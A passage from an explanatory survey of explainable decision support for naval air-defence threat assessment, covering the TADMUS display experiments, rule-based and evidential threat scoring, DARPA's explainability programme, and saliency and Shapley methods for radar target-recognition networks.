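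"Descending" and "accelerating" are missing from the table because they appeared under every hypothesis in the mock-up, so they could not help an officer choose between them. Rummel also offered a shorter list that left out such shared evidence. Of the 11 officers whose preferred screens he recorded, eight chose the full list, two chose the shorter one and one left out the evidence window. Most of these officers apparently preferred completeness to saving a few seconds, although they gave their opinions in an interview rather than while defending a ship.

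Counting the assumptions behind each explanation can mislead, because the count doesn't show whether they share a cause. Attack needs one assumption and distress needs three, which makes attack look like the better explanation, but one electrical fault could disable IFF, radio and navigation together. If each system failed independently on one flight in 100, all three would fail together on one flight in a million. An electrical fault that disabled all three on one flight in 10,000 would be 100 times as common.

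The attack story may not need its assumption either, as the pilot may not have switched on the radar yet. There could also be a better story that is not on the screen, because the software worked from a fixed set of conclusions that its designers had to think of beforehand. For example, a healthy aircraft whose pilot was not listening to the warning frequency would fit neither column well.

The designers hoped that showing counter-evidence would reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. They had some support from an earlier study of Army intelligence analysts, in which displays that explicitly showed uncertainty about enemy positions reduced the bias. However, Liebhaber and Feher later reported that experienced air defence personnel fitted conflicting data into their first idea of an aircraft rather than abandoning that idea, and in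 about 36 per cent of cases they explained the mismatch. A ready-made list of assumptions could make this easier by giving the officer excuses for evidence that ought to cause doubt.

### The eight-team experiment

Morrison and colleagues tested the display with eight expert teams, each led by a captain and a tactical action officer. In a simulated control room, the teams worked through four peacekeeping scenarios with many contacts, little time and several aircraft of unclear intent. Each team completed two scenarios with its usual displays and two with the new display added. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour either condition.

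The researchers asked each team at set moments which contacts mattered most, and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts with the display early and midway through a scenario. The display made no difference late in the scenario, perhaps because the dangerous contacts had become obvious by then. Finding them early leaves time to query a contact or send an aircraft to look at it.

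Teams with the display were also significantly more likely to take defensive action in time against an imminent threat. They did not issue more warnings or point fire control radars at aircraft more often than before. Some of the experts thought these two measures were weak indicators of performance, because a commander who understood the situation clearly might reasonably avoid provoking a doubtful contact.

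The teams talked less when they had the display, mainly because they had less need to read sensor data aloud. They also asked fewer clarifying questions about speed, height, IFF and identity. This is a gain because the false reports on the Vincennes that the aircraft was descending spread by voice. The researchers had wondered whether officers would use the time they saved to discuss what a contact intended, but the amount of such discussion did not change. The recordings therefore give no sign that the evidence panel led teams to debate their assessments more, though officers may have read the panel and thought about it silently.

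Observers checked once a minute whether each officer was attending to the display, and officers were doing so in 66 per cent of the checks. Officers rated its usefulness 5.97 out of 7 and its ease of use 4.16 out of 5. Their use and opinion of the individual panels varied considerably.

| Panel | What it showed | How officers used or judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Track Summary | Current speed, height, identity and sensor data | Among the most used |
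| Track Profile | Height and distance over time, with weapon ranges | Among the most used; gave information that existing displays did not readily provide |
| Response Manager | Planned actions and when to take them | Among the most used |
| Basis for Assessment | Evidence, counter-evidence and assumptions | Used less often; a substantial help when data conflicted and time allowed |
| Comparison to Norms | How well the contact matched typical threats | Disliked, and little used as intended |
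| Track Priority List | The most urgent contacts | Officers wanted more contacts and a more graphic layout |
| Alerts List | Recent warnings, as text | Harder to use than the graphic panels |

The designers built Comparison to Norms for feature matching, the strategy officers use most, but they dropped it from the next version and kept the evidence panel. Experienced officers may not need software to match patterns for them when they can do it at a glance from a plot of the aircraft's path. The evidence panel listed the evidence for and against a threat, which is harder for officers to do in their heads, but they needed time to read it.

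### What the experiment could not separate

Teams used all the panels together, so the improvement may have come entirely from the quick-look panels rather than the evidence list. The new display also both explained its assessments and presented the ship's data more clearly, whereas the comparison condition had only the old screens. A fairer test of explanation would give both groups the clearer data and only one group the explanations.

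Officers rated the evidence panel highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft, but the published results include no comparison of mistaken engagements to confirm this. Such a comparison would probably have needed many more runs, because the earlier tests produced only two wrong engagements.

Eight teams is a small sample, even though they produced 32 runs. At least one of the statistical tests appears to treat the runs as 16 separate pairs, two from each team. Pairs from the same team probably resemble each other, so they are weaker evidence than pairs from 16 different teams. The teams also used an earlier version of the display than the one Morrison and colleagues describe in most detail. The earlier version had no built-in map, and officers had to find the selected contact again on a separate screen.

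The simulator also fed its data directly into the display, whereas on a real ship the data would come from radar, IFF and other sensors. The experiment therefore did not test what officers would do if the evidence list contained a false entry, such as an IFF reply from the wrong aircraft.

### Later tests and redesign

*Eye Tracking in Tactical Decision Making Environments* (Morrison, Marshall and colleagues, 1997) reports where seven officers looked while using the display. The officers looked at it about 5.5 times a minute, and their average glance lasted less than three seconds, long enough to read about 12 words at the speed assumed earlier for a 40-word explanation. The captains took longer glances than the tactical action officers, and both groups' glances were somewhat longer in the busier scenario.

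The same paper explains why the researchers had not simply removed one panel at a time. The information in the panels overlapped, and expert officers are good at finding missing information elsewhere, so their performance without a panel might not show what it had contributed.

*A benchmark usability study of the tactical decision making under stress* (Schmorrow, 1998) examined how easy the display was to use. *The Impact of a Response Management Tool on Air Warfare* (St. John, 1998) examined how a tool for managing responses affected decisions. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1998) wrote in *Implications of Decision Making Research for Decision Support and Displays* that much work remained on designing such systems and training people to use them.

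The programme's last experiment was to combine the display with training. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith planned to compare eight six-person teams that had both with eight that had neither. Four teams had taken part by 1999. During training, an instructor would replay a scenario on the display and pause it at difficult moments so that the team could discuss them. An officer could then study the reasons for an assessment without the time pressure that made the evidence panel hard to use in action.

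In 2002, Liebhaber and Feher judged the display a success overall, but wrote that researchers had done little work on the threat assessment ideas behind the evidence panel. Experienced Navy personnel had found the panel's method of rating and ranking threats too simple. The panel could list every input accurately and still give the commander a poor assessment, because the software weighed those inputs badly.

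Air defence officers also wanted the evidence beside the contact on the map. They preferred "high", "medium" and "low" to a numerical threat rating because they thought a number implied more precision than was justified. Liebhaber and Feher were still drafting guidelines for a redesigned panel, to go with a new model for scoring threats.

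## Threat scores built from readable rules, and what they cost in performance

Liebhaber and Feher built their new scoring model by copying how experienced US Navy personnel rate aircraft. The personnel had spent an average of three and a half years at sea in Aegis air defence roles. They drew on 18 cues between them but typically used only 6 to 13 to assess an aircraft. The researchers weighted each cue by how often and how early the personnel used it.

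An officer can follow every step in calculating a threat score from readable rules. But a commander gains little from that if an opaque model would have produced a better label, so the performance of readable models matters as much as their clarity.

### A template and six cues

The calculation starts from a template, a set of expectations about one type of aircraft. An airliner template, for example, contains an airliner's normal altitudes and speeds and a baseline threat rating from 1 to 7. The software then compares the track with the template on six cues, in order of importance: origin, IFF mode, intelligence reports, altitude, nearness to an air lane, and radar signature (the emissions that indicate what kind of radar the aircraft carries).

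The software keeps a threat rating and a score for how well the track fits the template. Each cue raises or lowers the threat rating by an amount that Liebhaber and Feher obtained from experienced personnel. The fit score starts at 100 per cent and falls by the cue's weight whenever an observation lies outside the expected range. If all six cues match, the software stops. Otherwise it checks the template's remaining cues, such as speed, course and recent manoeuvres. Each match among these restores some of the fit score, and the software stops when the score returns to 100 per cent or no cues remain.

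The table shows an imagined track near a coast, starting from an airliner template. The rating scale and the two speed adjustments come from Liebhaber and Feher, and the other figures are invented.

| Cue | Expected of an airliner | Observed | Fit | Threat rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | | 100% | 2.0 |
| Origin | Civil airport | Civil airport | 100% | 1.8 |
| IFF mode | Civil reply | Civil reply | 100% | 1.5 |
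| Intelligence report | No warning | No warning | 100% | 1.5 |
| Altitude | Above 20,000 feet | 9,000 feet | 88% | 2.5 |
| Air lane | Inside | 3 miles outside | 78% | 3.1 |
| Radar signature | Weather radar | Nothing detected | 70% | 3.4 |
| Speed, if slow | Below 300 knots at this height | 250 knots (adds 0.2) | 75% | 3.6 |
| Speed, if fast | Below 300 knots at this height | 500 knots (adds 1.8) | 65% | 5.2 |

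If a display divided the scale into equal thirds, the slow aircraft would now be a "medium" threat and the fast one "high". An officer could see that the whole difference of 1.6 points came from speed, and check the speed against another radar. Speed is not one of the six main cues, so the software would not have used it if the aircraft had been at the expected height, inside the lane and using a weather radar.

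The choice of template can matter more than any cue. If the software used a fighter template with a baseline of 4.5 and the same adjustments, the slow aircraft would score 6.1 instead of 3.6 on identical sensor data. A commander who doubts a rating should therefore first ask what type of aircraft the software assumed. Liebhaber and Feher only inferred that people use templates, and did not study how people choose one.

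Participants in the studies kept their first template even when the data conflicted with it. The model has the same weakness, because a poor fit makes the software examine more cues but never try another template. A designer could fix this by having the software try a second template when the fit is poor. At a fit of 65 per cent, for example, it could reassess the track as a fighter and show both ratings.

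One conflicting reading among the six main cues was also likely to change people's ratings, whatever the overall pattern. IFF mode ranks second among those cues, so the false military reply on the Vincennes would probably have counted heavily in this model too.

### The proposed display and its test

Liebhaber and Feher designed a window that lists the cues from most to least important, with the measured value of each in the middle. Bars on the left show how much a cue raised the rating, and bars on the right show how much it lowered it. They required the list to contain the same cues that the algorithm uses, which keeps the explanation faithful to the algorithm. The bars also discourage officers from relying on the top few lines. This is a real risk because earlier experiments found that the order of information affected how Navy and Army air defence officers made judgments.

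A smaller version of the window shows the history of the threat rating and of the track's numbers. Officers who reviewed the design had asked for both. On the Vincennes, a history of track numbers could have warned the operator who called up 4474 that the airliner's number had changed to 4131.

Liebhaber and Feher tested the algorithm by comparing its ratings with those of 17 experienced participants in an earlier experiment. The correlation was .708 (p = .022), and they concluded that the algorithm performed within the range of human experts. It accounted for roughly half of the variation in the participants' ratings (r² ≈ 0.5). However, a correlation of that size with that p-value corresponds to only about ten tracks, so the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, running from about .14 (weak agreement) to .93 (almost perfect agreement).

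Agreement with experienced people doesn't show that a model is right, particularly when the model copies their habits. The algorithm rated enemy tracks significantly higher than friendly ones, which is closer to a test of accuracy. But Liebhaber and Feher give no rate of missed attackers or false alarms, so a commander can't learn from their results how often a "high" rating is correct.

### Networks that can represent ignorance

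Many combat systems use simpler if-then rules. In *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water*, a report for Australia's defence research organisation, Hammond (2017) argues that such rules work poorly when data is incomplete. A rule based on whether an aircraft is following its flight plan needs a yes or a no, even when the ship has no copy of the plan.

An evidential network handles this by leaving some belief uncommitted. Benavoli, Ristic and colleagues, in *An Application of Evidential Networks to Threat Assessment*, built one for air combat with 13 linked variables. Three sums, which they chose for illustration, form its core:

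hostile intent = evasive manoeuvre + 2 × fire control radar + countermeasures + political climate + non-friendly

capability = weapon range + imminence of attack

threat = hostile intent + capability

Each term in the first sum is 0 or 1, and each term in the second ranges from 0 to 2, so the threat score ranges from 0 to 10. An officer could add the terms by hand, but the difficulty is that some of them are uncertain, such as whether the aircraft is friendly.

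Benavoli and colleagues assume that an aircraft that does not send an IFF reply is non-friendly in only 10 to 30 per cent of cases. The network therefore assigns a belief of 0.10 to "non-friendly" and 0.70 to "friendly", and leaves the remaining 0.20 uncommitted. To produce a single probability, it splits the uncommitted part equally between the two, which gives a 20 per cent chance that the aircraft is non-friendly.

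Hammond points out that an ordinary Bayesian network, which stores only probabilities, cannot distinguish total ignorance from evidence that makes every outcome equally likely. The difference matters to a commander because one more sensor reading may settle the question if the system has no evidence, while a contact with strong evidence on both sides may stay doubtful after several more.

The network's rules are readable enough for someone to find a fault in them by hand. Benavoli and colleagues use the same 10 to 30 per cent range for an aircraft that is not following a flight plan. To combine the two pieces of evidence, the network multiplies the beliefs, discards the contradictory combinations and rescales the rest. For an aircraft that has neither answered IFF nor followed a flight plan, this gives:

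- belief in "non-friendly": (0.10 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.10 × 0.20) ÷ 0.86 = 0.058
- uncommitted belief: (0.20 × 0.20) ÷ 0.86 = 0.047
- probability of being non-friendly: 0.058 + half of 0.047 = about 8 per cent

A second suspicious sign has lowered the probability from 20 per cent to 8, because each rule already allows for most such aircraft being friendly, and combining the rules counts this twice. Engineers could correct the error before the system went to sea. A commander who saw only "no IFF reply, no flight plan" on a screen would have no reason to suspect that the second item had lowered the score.

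#### Asking what would change the score

Numerical beliefs are hard to explain in words. In *Explaining Evidential Analyses*, Lowrance (1989) wrote that systems that use them could explain their conclusions only in rudimentary ways, and proposed sensitivity analysis to address this. The software changes one input, recalculates the result and reports how far it moved, which shows the user what would change the answer.

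Benavoli and colleagues tried this on an imagined intruder. With its fire control radar on, the most likely threat levels were 7 and 8 out of 10. With the radar off, they were 4 and 5. Reversing the evidence about an evasive manoeuvre or a flight plan changed the result much less. (The formula counts the radar double, which implies a shift of two points, so the published shift of three seems to be a mistake.)

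An enemy could also use sensitivity analysis to learn what to hide. A pilot who knew the formula could look less threatening by keeping the fire control radar off for as long as possible. The commander can learn from the same result that "radar off" is weak reassurance when an attacker could easily keep the radar off.

*Explainability in threat assessment with evidential networks and sensitivity spaces* (Kowalski, Zocholl and Jousselme, 2020) applies the method to ships that might damage undersea communication cables. It assesses four vessels and compares how much each piece of information affected the result. The network also includes the quality of each source, so it can show how the assessment changes when a source is only partly reliable, which is the kind of information the Gettysburg's crew needed about their IFF.

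These networks take time to calculate. The 13 variables in Benavoli and colleagues' network have more than 2.6 million possible combinations, and a direct calculation had not finished after 48 hours. The same computer finished in three to five seconds by working through small groups of variables. At that speed, testing all eight inputs in turn would take 24 to 40 seconds, longer than the 15 seconds available against the faster missile in the earlier example. The software can shorten this by recalculating only the affected part of the network, and a modern computer would be faster. Hammond still lists the added mathematical complexity as a notable drawback.

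### Preparing answers to an officer's objections

An officer who disagrees with a recommendation usually has a particular objection in mind. In *Argumentation-based Decision Support in Naval Command & Control*, Irandoust and Benaskeur designed a system for the Canadian Navy that prepares answers to such objections in advance. The system deals with the order in which a ship should engage several threats, a step that comes after classification.

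Suppose missile B is more dangerous than missile A, but the software recommends engaging A first, the opposite of what most officers would expect. It recommends this order because A will have entered a blind zone of the ship's fire control radar by the time the ship has dealt with B, while B will still be visible after the ship has dealt with A.

The system finds such reasons while it searches for a plan, by storing the constraints that each rejected plan would break. The reasons are therefore faithful and don't have to be reconstructed later. Irandoust and Benaskeur divide the constraints into those the crew cannot change, such as the rules of engagement or the amount of ammunition, and those it may be able to do something about, such as a blind zone or a busy radar. One constraint of the first kind is enough to rule out a plan, so the system shows it immediately. For the second kind, the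 system shows the few arguments that answer the most likely objections and keeps the others until the officer asks.

An officer might object that the ship could wait until the target leaves the blind zone. The system's prepared answer could be that the target will be out of weapon range by then. If the officer suggests turning the ship, the system might answer that there is too little time, or that the turn would put more dangerous missiles into a blind zone.

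Irandoust and Benaskeur wanted to help operators who reject good advice because they do not understand it, so they rank arguments by persuasiveness. This is risky when the advice is wrong. A Patriot crew trained to trust its software needed reasons to doubt the label more than better arguments for it. The Navy's earlier evidence panel did list the counter-evidence. The paper reports no test with operators, so it gives no evidence on whether the prepared answers would help them or only persuade them.

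Work was under way to extend the same analysis to threat evaluation. Good answers are harder to prepare there because the intentions of an approaching aircraft's crew are unknown, unlike the ship's own ammunition, radar coverage and blind zones. If an officer objects that "it could be an airliner with a broken radio", the software may have no decisive reply, and an honest explanation would have to state that.

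### The trade-off that DARPA assumed

"Performance" can mean accuracy, speed or robustness. Accuracy is how often the label is right, with missed attackers and false alarms counted separately. Speed includes the time to calculate a label and the time a person needs to use it. Robustness is how well accuracy holds up when data are missing, unfamiliar or deliberately deceptive. A readable model may do well on one measure and badly on another.

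The best-known statement of the trade-off comes from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. In May 2017, DARPA began a four-year Explainable AI programme with 11 teams developing new systems. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe an apparent tension in which the most accurate methods, such as deep learning, are often the least explainable, while decision trees are easy to explain but less accurate. They illustrate it with a graph of learning performance against explainability that they call "notional", so its positions are not measurements.

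The programme pursued three strategies. Some researchers altered deep networks so that they learned more explainable features, some improved models that people could already read, and others built approximate explanations of opaque models by experimenting with their inputs and outputs. The testing plan included systems with full, partial and no explanations, and a leading system that could not produce explanations. Comparing the explainable systems with that leading system would measure any performance lost by making a system explainable.

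Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) reported evidence in their retrospective, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, that explainability can improve performance. They suggested that training a system to give reasons as well as answers provides extra guidance, which may help it learn a better representation of the problem. They added that this may not hold in every case and that researchers still had to work out when it does.

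The retrospective weakens the assumption that explanation always reduces accuracy, but it does not measure any loss. DARPA had planned to test the systems on common problems, then decided that it would learn more from a variety of tasks. About 12,700 people took part in the resulting studies, about 10,800 of them without a researcher's guidance. Because the tasks differed so much, it is hard to tell from the results how much accuracy a team gave up for a readable model. The results also provide little evidence about officers in a control room.

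### Tables of facts and raw signals

Rudin argues that designers should build interpretable models from the start instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. In a later paper, summarised in *Transparent AI* (2025), she and her colleagues hold that interpretable models can match or outperform opaque ones in many high-stakes applications. *Transparent AI* agrees for cases where the relationships in the data are fairly simple or well understood.

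The case for readable rules is strongest for structured data, where each column already has a clear meaning. A track, for example, has columns for speed, height, distance and IFF reply. Sensors and earlier software have already done the hard part, which is turning echoes into these values. Many models may then fit the table about equally well, and one of them may be simple enough to read. An opaque model performs better only if it finds patterns in the columns that the simple one misses.

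This advantage varies widely in recent comparisons, which use general tabular data rather than combat tracks. *XNNTab* (2025) compares a neural network designed to be interpretable with three opaque models and two traditional readable ones, logistic regression and decision trees. The scores below are macro F1, which has a maximum of 1 and gives rare and common categories equal weight. That suits threat classification, where hostile tracks may be rare.

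| Dataset | Best opaque model | Better of the two traditional readable models | XNNTab |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD | 0.815 | 0.787 | 0.795 |
| CH | 0.751 | 0.735 | 0.752 |
| CR | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.700 |
| SB | 0.957 | 0.921 | 0.948 |
| CO | 0.942 | 0.844 | 0.878 |
| GE | 0.638 | 0.448 | 0.634 |
| CA | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.955 |

On five of the seven datasets, a traditional readable model came within 0.05 of the best opaque one. On GE it fell 0.19 short, so simple rules are not always good enough. The newer interpretable network nearly closed that gap, but remained 0.064 behind the best opaque model on CO. How much performance a readable model loses therefore depends on the data and on which readable model the designer tries.

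A model that researchers class as interpretable may still take a long time to read. An officer could follow a decision tree with five branches during an engagement, but would need an afternoon for one with 500. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes another way to explain a classification, by pointing to similar past cases. An explanation such as "most like these six recorded fighters" is quick to read and suits officers who already judge aircraft by matching patterns, though they would still have to trust the software's measure of similarity.

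Readable models can also take longer to train. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets and found that models designed to use a sparse structure took significantly longer. This delay matters little for a warship, since engineers can train the model ashore, but it would matter more if they had to retrain it quickly after an enemy changed tactics.

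A small loss of accuracy may be worth accepting if officers can correct more of the remaining errors. Suppose an opaque classifier labels 96 tracks in 100 correctly and a readable one labels 94. The readable one leaves fewer errors after review only if its reasons raise officers' net corrections (errors fixed minus correct labels wrongly overturned) by more than two per 100 tracks. Testing the two models without officers cannot show whether that happens.

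The argument from structured data is weaker for raw images and signals. *Transparent AI* accepts that opaque models may have a larger advantage with high-dimensional data and subtle patterns. A radar image can contain many thousands of pixels, and no single pixel represents a gun barrel the way a table column represents speed. Someone must first find the useful features, and deep networks are good at learning them from examples. Rudin still includes computer vision among the fields where interpretable models could replace opaque ones.

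Designers can also combine the two approaches by having a neural network identify an object in an image and pass its answer to a readable threat model. The officer would see that "fighter, 90 per cent" raised the rating by two points. That explanation would be accurate, but it would not show why the network identified the object as a fighter.

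## Neural networks that recognise targets in radar images, and the methods for explaining them

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images are a good case for studying how a neural network identifies the objects that a threat model then rates. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested recognition software on MSTAR, a public set of SAR images of ten military vehicles. Neural networks now identify the vehicle correctly about 99 per cent of the time. But a network trained and tested only on images with the vehicle erased still identifies it correctly 73 per cent of the time. A useful explanation would show whether a network relied on the vehicle or on the ground around it.

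### What a radar image shows

A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes from many points along its path. This gives a sharper image than its antenna could produce from one point. The radar works at night and through cloud. The brightness of each pixel records how strongly a patch of ground reflected the pulse. The image has no colour, and a vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points, often without a recognisable outline.

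*Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) divides a radar image of a vehicle into target, shadow and clutter. The target region contains the bright reflections from the vehicle. The shadow is the dark area behind it that the radar beam cannot reach, and its outline can give information about the vehicle's shape. Clutter is everything else, mainly reflections from the surrounding ground.

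The same vehicle looks different in a SAR image if the radar's direction or depression angle (how steeply it points down) changes. An officer who would recognise a tank in a photograph may not recognise it in a SAR image, so highlighting part of the SAR image helps that officer less than highlighting part of a photograph would.

### From pixels to class scores

A convolutional neural network turns the image into a score for each type of vehicle. Its first layer slides small filters across the image. A 3 × 3 filter multiplies nine neighbouring pixels by nine learned weights and adds up the results, which gives a high value wherever the pixels match the filter's pattern, such as a bright spot beside a dark one. The values from one filter form a grid called a feature map. Ras and colleagues write a typical layer as:

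new maps = maxpool(ReLU(old maps ∗ filters + biases))

The star stands for sliding the filters across the maps. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small block, which shrinks the maps. Later layers apply new filters to the maps from earlier layers, so each new value depends on a larger part of the image. The last layer uses another set of weights to combine the final features into one score per vehicle type.

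A function called softmax converts the scores into percentages by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total of the results. Scores of 4 for a T-72 tank, 2 for a BMP-2 infantry carrier and 1 for a truck become about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. The percentages add up to 100 across the types in the training data, so the network still labels a vehicle of any other type as one of those types.

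As in other neural networks, nobody chooses what a feature responds to, and one feature may combine reflections from the turret, the tracks and the grass. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such features with the terms of a readable sum: 0.35 × red colour + 0.40 × round shape + 0.25 × small size = apple. The last layer of a SAR network calculates a similar sum, but with terms such as "feature 211", which don't correspond to anything an officer could name.

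### Recognising a tank by the field around it

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained networks on whole images, on images with the pixels in a square over the vehicle set to zero, and on the vehicle alone. He used MSTAR and a newer collection, ATRNet-STAR, which contains 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes. The table gives the percentage of test images the networks identified correctly.

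| Part of the image used | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1 | 90.8 | 22.8 |
| Background only | 73.3 | 63.3 | 6.9 |
| Vehicle only | 98.5 | 87.3 | 30.8 |
| Random guessing | 10.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

On MSTAR, erasing the square left only a 16-pixel border of ground. The square was the same size for every vehicle, so the network could not infer the vehicle's size from it. On ATRNet-STAR, where vehicles are not always centred, Shaya also trained a network on the square's position alone, and it reached only 5.2 per cent accuracy.

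A separate network was trained on each kind of image, so the 73 per cent accuracy shows that the ground contains enough information to identify most MSTAR vehicles, but not how much a network trained on whole images uses it. An earlier experiment by Belloni and colleagues, which Shaya summarises, tested this more directly. The accuracy of a network trained on whole images fell from 98 to 33 per cent when they removed the clutter from the test images, and to 27 per cent when they covered the vehicle instead. Some of the fall to 33 per cent may have occurred because the altered images looked unlike anything in the training data.

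Networks trained in two simple scenes and tested in three new, cluttered ones did better without the background, so the background had been misleading them. If a classifier was trained on vehicles in open fields, a commander could expect the same problem when the enemy parks beside a factory.

The 63.3 per cent on ATRNet-STAR may somewhat exaggerate the effect, because the images were divided at random between training and testing. Of two nearly identical views of one vehicle on the same patch of ground, one can be in the training set and the other in the test set.

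Li and colleagues traced part of the problem on MSTAR to brightness. They measured how far the target stands out from the ground with the signal-to-clutter ratio:

ratio in decibels = 20 × log₁₀(average target brightness ÷ average clutter brightness)

A target four times as bright as the ground has a ratio of about 12 decibels. Each vehicle type's ratio was similar in the training and test images, which gave the networks a clue unrelated to the vehicle's design. When the researchers adjusted the ground's brightness to give all types a similar range of ratios, the networks relied less on the clutter. Large networks still used the texture of the ground, which the adjustment had not changed.

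Training on more radar data has not removed the shortcut. Shaya tested SARATR-X, a network first trained on about 180,000 SAR images. With the vehicle erased, it scored 79.2 per cent on MSTAR and 67.5 per cent on ATRNet-STAR, higher than the network first trained on photographs. On new scenes, SARATR-X's accuracy was 16.8 per cent. Shaya suggests that it may have learned to model terrain especially well, but has not tested this.

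### Heat maps

A saliency map, or heat map, answers the question "Which parts of the image raised the score for this label?" One of the best-known methods, Grad-CAM, starts with the feature maps in the network's last convolutional layer. It calculates how much the label's score would rise if a value in a feature map rose slightly, and averages this over all Z positions in the map to get a weight. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

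weight of map k = (1 ÷ Z) × Σ ∂(score) ÷ ∂(value of map k at each position)

heat at a position = ReLU(Σ weight of map k × value of map k at that position)

Suppose two feature maps have weights of 2 and −1. Where their values are 3 and 1, the heat is 5. Where their values are 1 and 4, the total is −2, so the heat is zero.

The resulting grid can be very coarse. Many common networks shrink the image 32-fold by the last layer, which leaves a 4 × 4 grid for an image 128 pixels wide. The median vehicle in ATRNet-STAR is 45 pixels across, or less than one and a half cells. Software enlarges the grid and blends the colours, so an officer might think the map highlights a turret when the grid is too coarse to separate the turret from the ground beside it.

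Score-CAM weights a network's feature maps without using gradients. It uses each map as a mask that dims the rest of the image, runs the network on the masked image and weights the map by the resulting score.

*A Multi-Weight Self-Matching Visual Explanation for CNNs on SAR Images* (2025) compares six of these methods on 14 SAR images of ships and aircraft. Grad-CAM's highlights spread too widely and sometimes fell on the background, which Sun, Zhang and colleagues attribute to the way SAR forms images. They propose a method whose highlights fit the targets closely.

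However, that method multiplies the feature maps by the image itself, so bright objects will tend to stand out whether or not the network relies on them. If the network had learned to recognise ships partly by the surrounding water, the untidy Grad-CAM map would be more faithful. Sun and colleagues judged the maps mainly by how well they covered the target, which cannot show which map better reflects what the network uses.

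Heat maps can also look nearly the same for different labels. In Rudin's example of a dog photograph, the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the evidence for "transverse flute". *CASE* (2025) tested for this by comparing the most salient 5 per cent of pixels for a network's two most likely labels. Its own method gave significantly different maps on every network tested (p < 0.0001). Grad-CAM often did not, particularly on two widely used designs, ResNet and VGG, though a non-significant result does not prove that two maps are identical. If an officer sees the same area highlighted for "tank" and "truck", the map gives no reason to prefer either label.

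An officer who doubts a label usually has an alternative in mind. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "Why a husky?" from "Why a husky and not a shih-tzu?", and points out that most saliency methods answer only the first, simpler question. For example, a vehicle's tracks may raise the score for "tank" but will not help distinguish a tank from a tracked bulldozer, which is also among the MSTAR vehicles.

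An analyst can therefore check at most part of the explanation a heat map offers. A photograph can show whether there is a turret in the highlighted area, but not whether the network responded to the turret or to something else in the same place.

### LIME and Shapley values

Some methods measure how the network's score changes when part of the image is hidden. LIME divides the image into patches of similar pixels, called superpixels, then makes copies with random combinations of patches hidden and records the network's score for each copy. It fits a weighted sum to these scores, giving more importance to copies that are closer to the original. A patch with a large positive coefficient supported the label. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) showed mathematically that LIME gives meaningful explanations for simple shape detectors. This is only a minimum requirement, because a deep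 network is far more complicated.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payment among players who earned it together. SHAP is a family of methods that applies them to a model's inputs. An input's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score over every order in which the inputs could be added:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is any set of inputs that leaves out input i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S are present. The sum runs over all such sets.

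Li and colleagues used the target, shadow and clutter as the three inputs. Suppose the network gives these invented scores for "T-72":

| Regions present | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Target | 4 |
| Shadow | 1 |
| Clutter | 3 |
| Target and shadow | 6 |
| Target and clutter | 8 |
| Shadow and clutter | 4 |
| All three | 10 |

The three regions can be added in six orders. In the order shadow, clutter, target, the shadow raises the score from 0 to 1, the clutter raises it to 4 and the target raises it to 10, so the regions add 1, 3 and 6.

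| Order | Target adds | Shadow adds | Clutter adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, shadow, clutter | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Target, clutter, shadow | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Shadow, target, clutter | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Shadow, clutter, target | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Clutter, target, shadow | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Clutter, shadow, target | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| **Average** | **5.0** | **1.5** | **3.5** |

The averages add up to the full score of 10, and 35 per cent of it came from the ground. When Li and colleagues tested eight real networks on MSTAR, the share from ground clutter ranged from 27 to 50 per cent. An engineer who chose the network with the highest test accuracy, 98.2 per cent, would have picked the one with the largest clutter share and the smallest target share.

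Shapley values depend on what replaces a missing input. Li and colleagues filled missing regions with faint random noise, because zeros could resemble a radar shadow. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show how much this choice can matter, using a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. If the replacement values are both 0, each input gets half the credit. If they are 1 for the first input and 0 for the second, the second gets all the credit. Both results are correct, because each measures the inputs' contributions relative to different replacement values.

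Explanation methods also often disagree with each other. Sarpong and Commey cite an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A commander who sees only one explanation would not know that another method might have ranked the inputs quite differently.

An officer cannot check an explanation such as "Clutter supplied 35 per cent of the score", because nothing outside the classifier can confirm the figure. The explanation is still a useful warning if the officer knows that the vehicle is on a kind of ground missing from the training data.

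### Altered images, similar images and named parts

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the image that the network would label differently. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) notes that any image with a different label would technically qualify, so a good counterfactual must stay close to the original. It should also look realistic, because a faint pattern of noise can sometimes change a network's label without resembling any real difference between vehicles.

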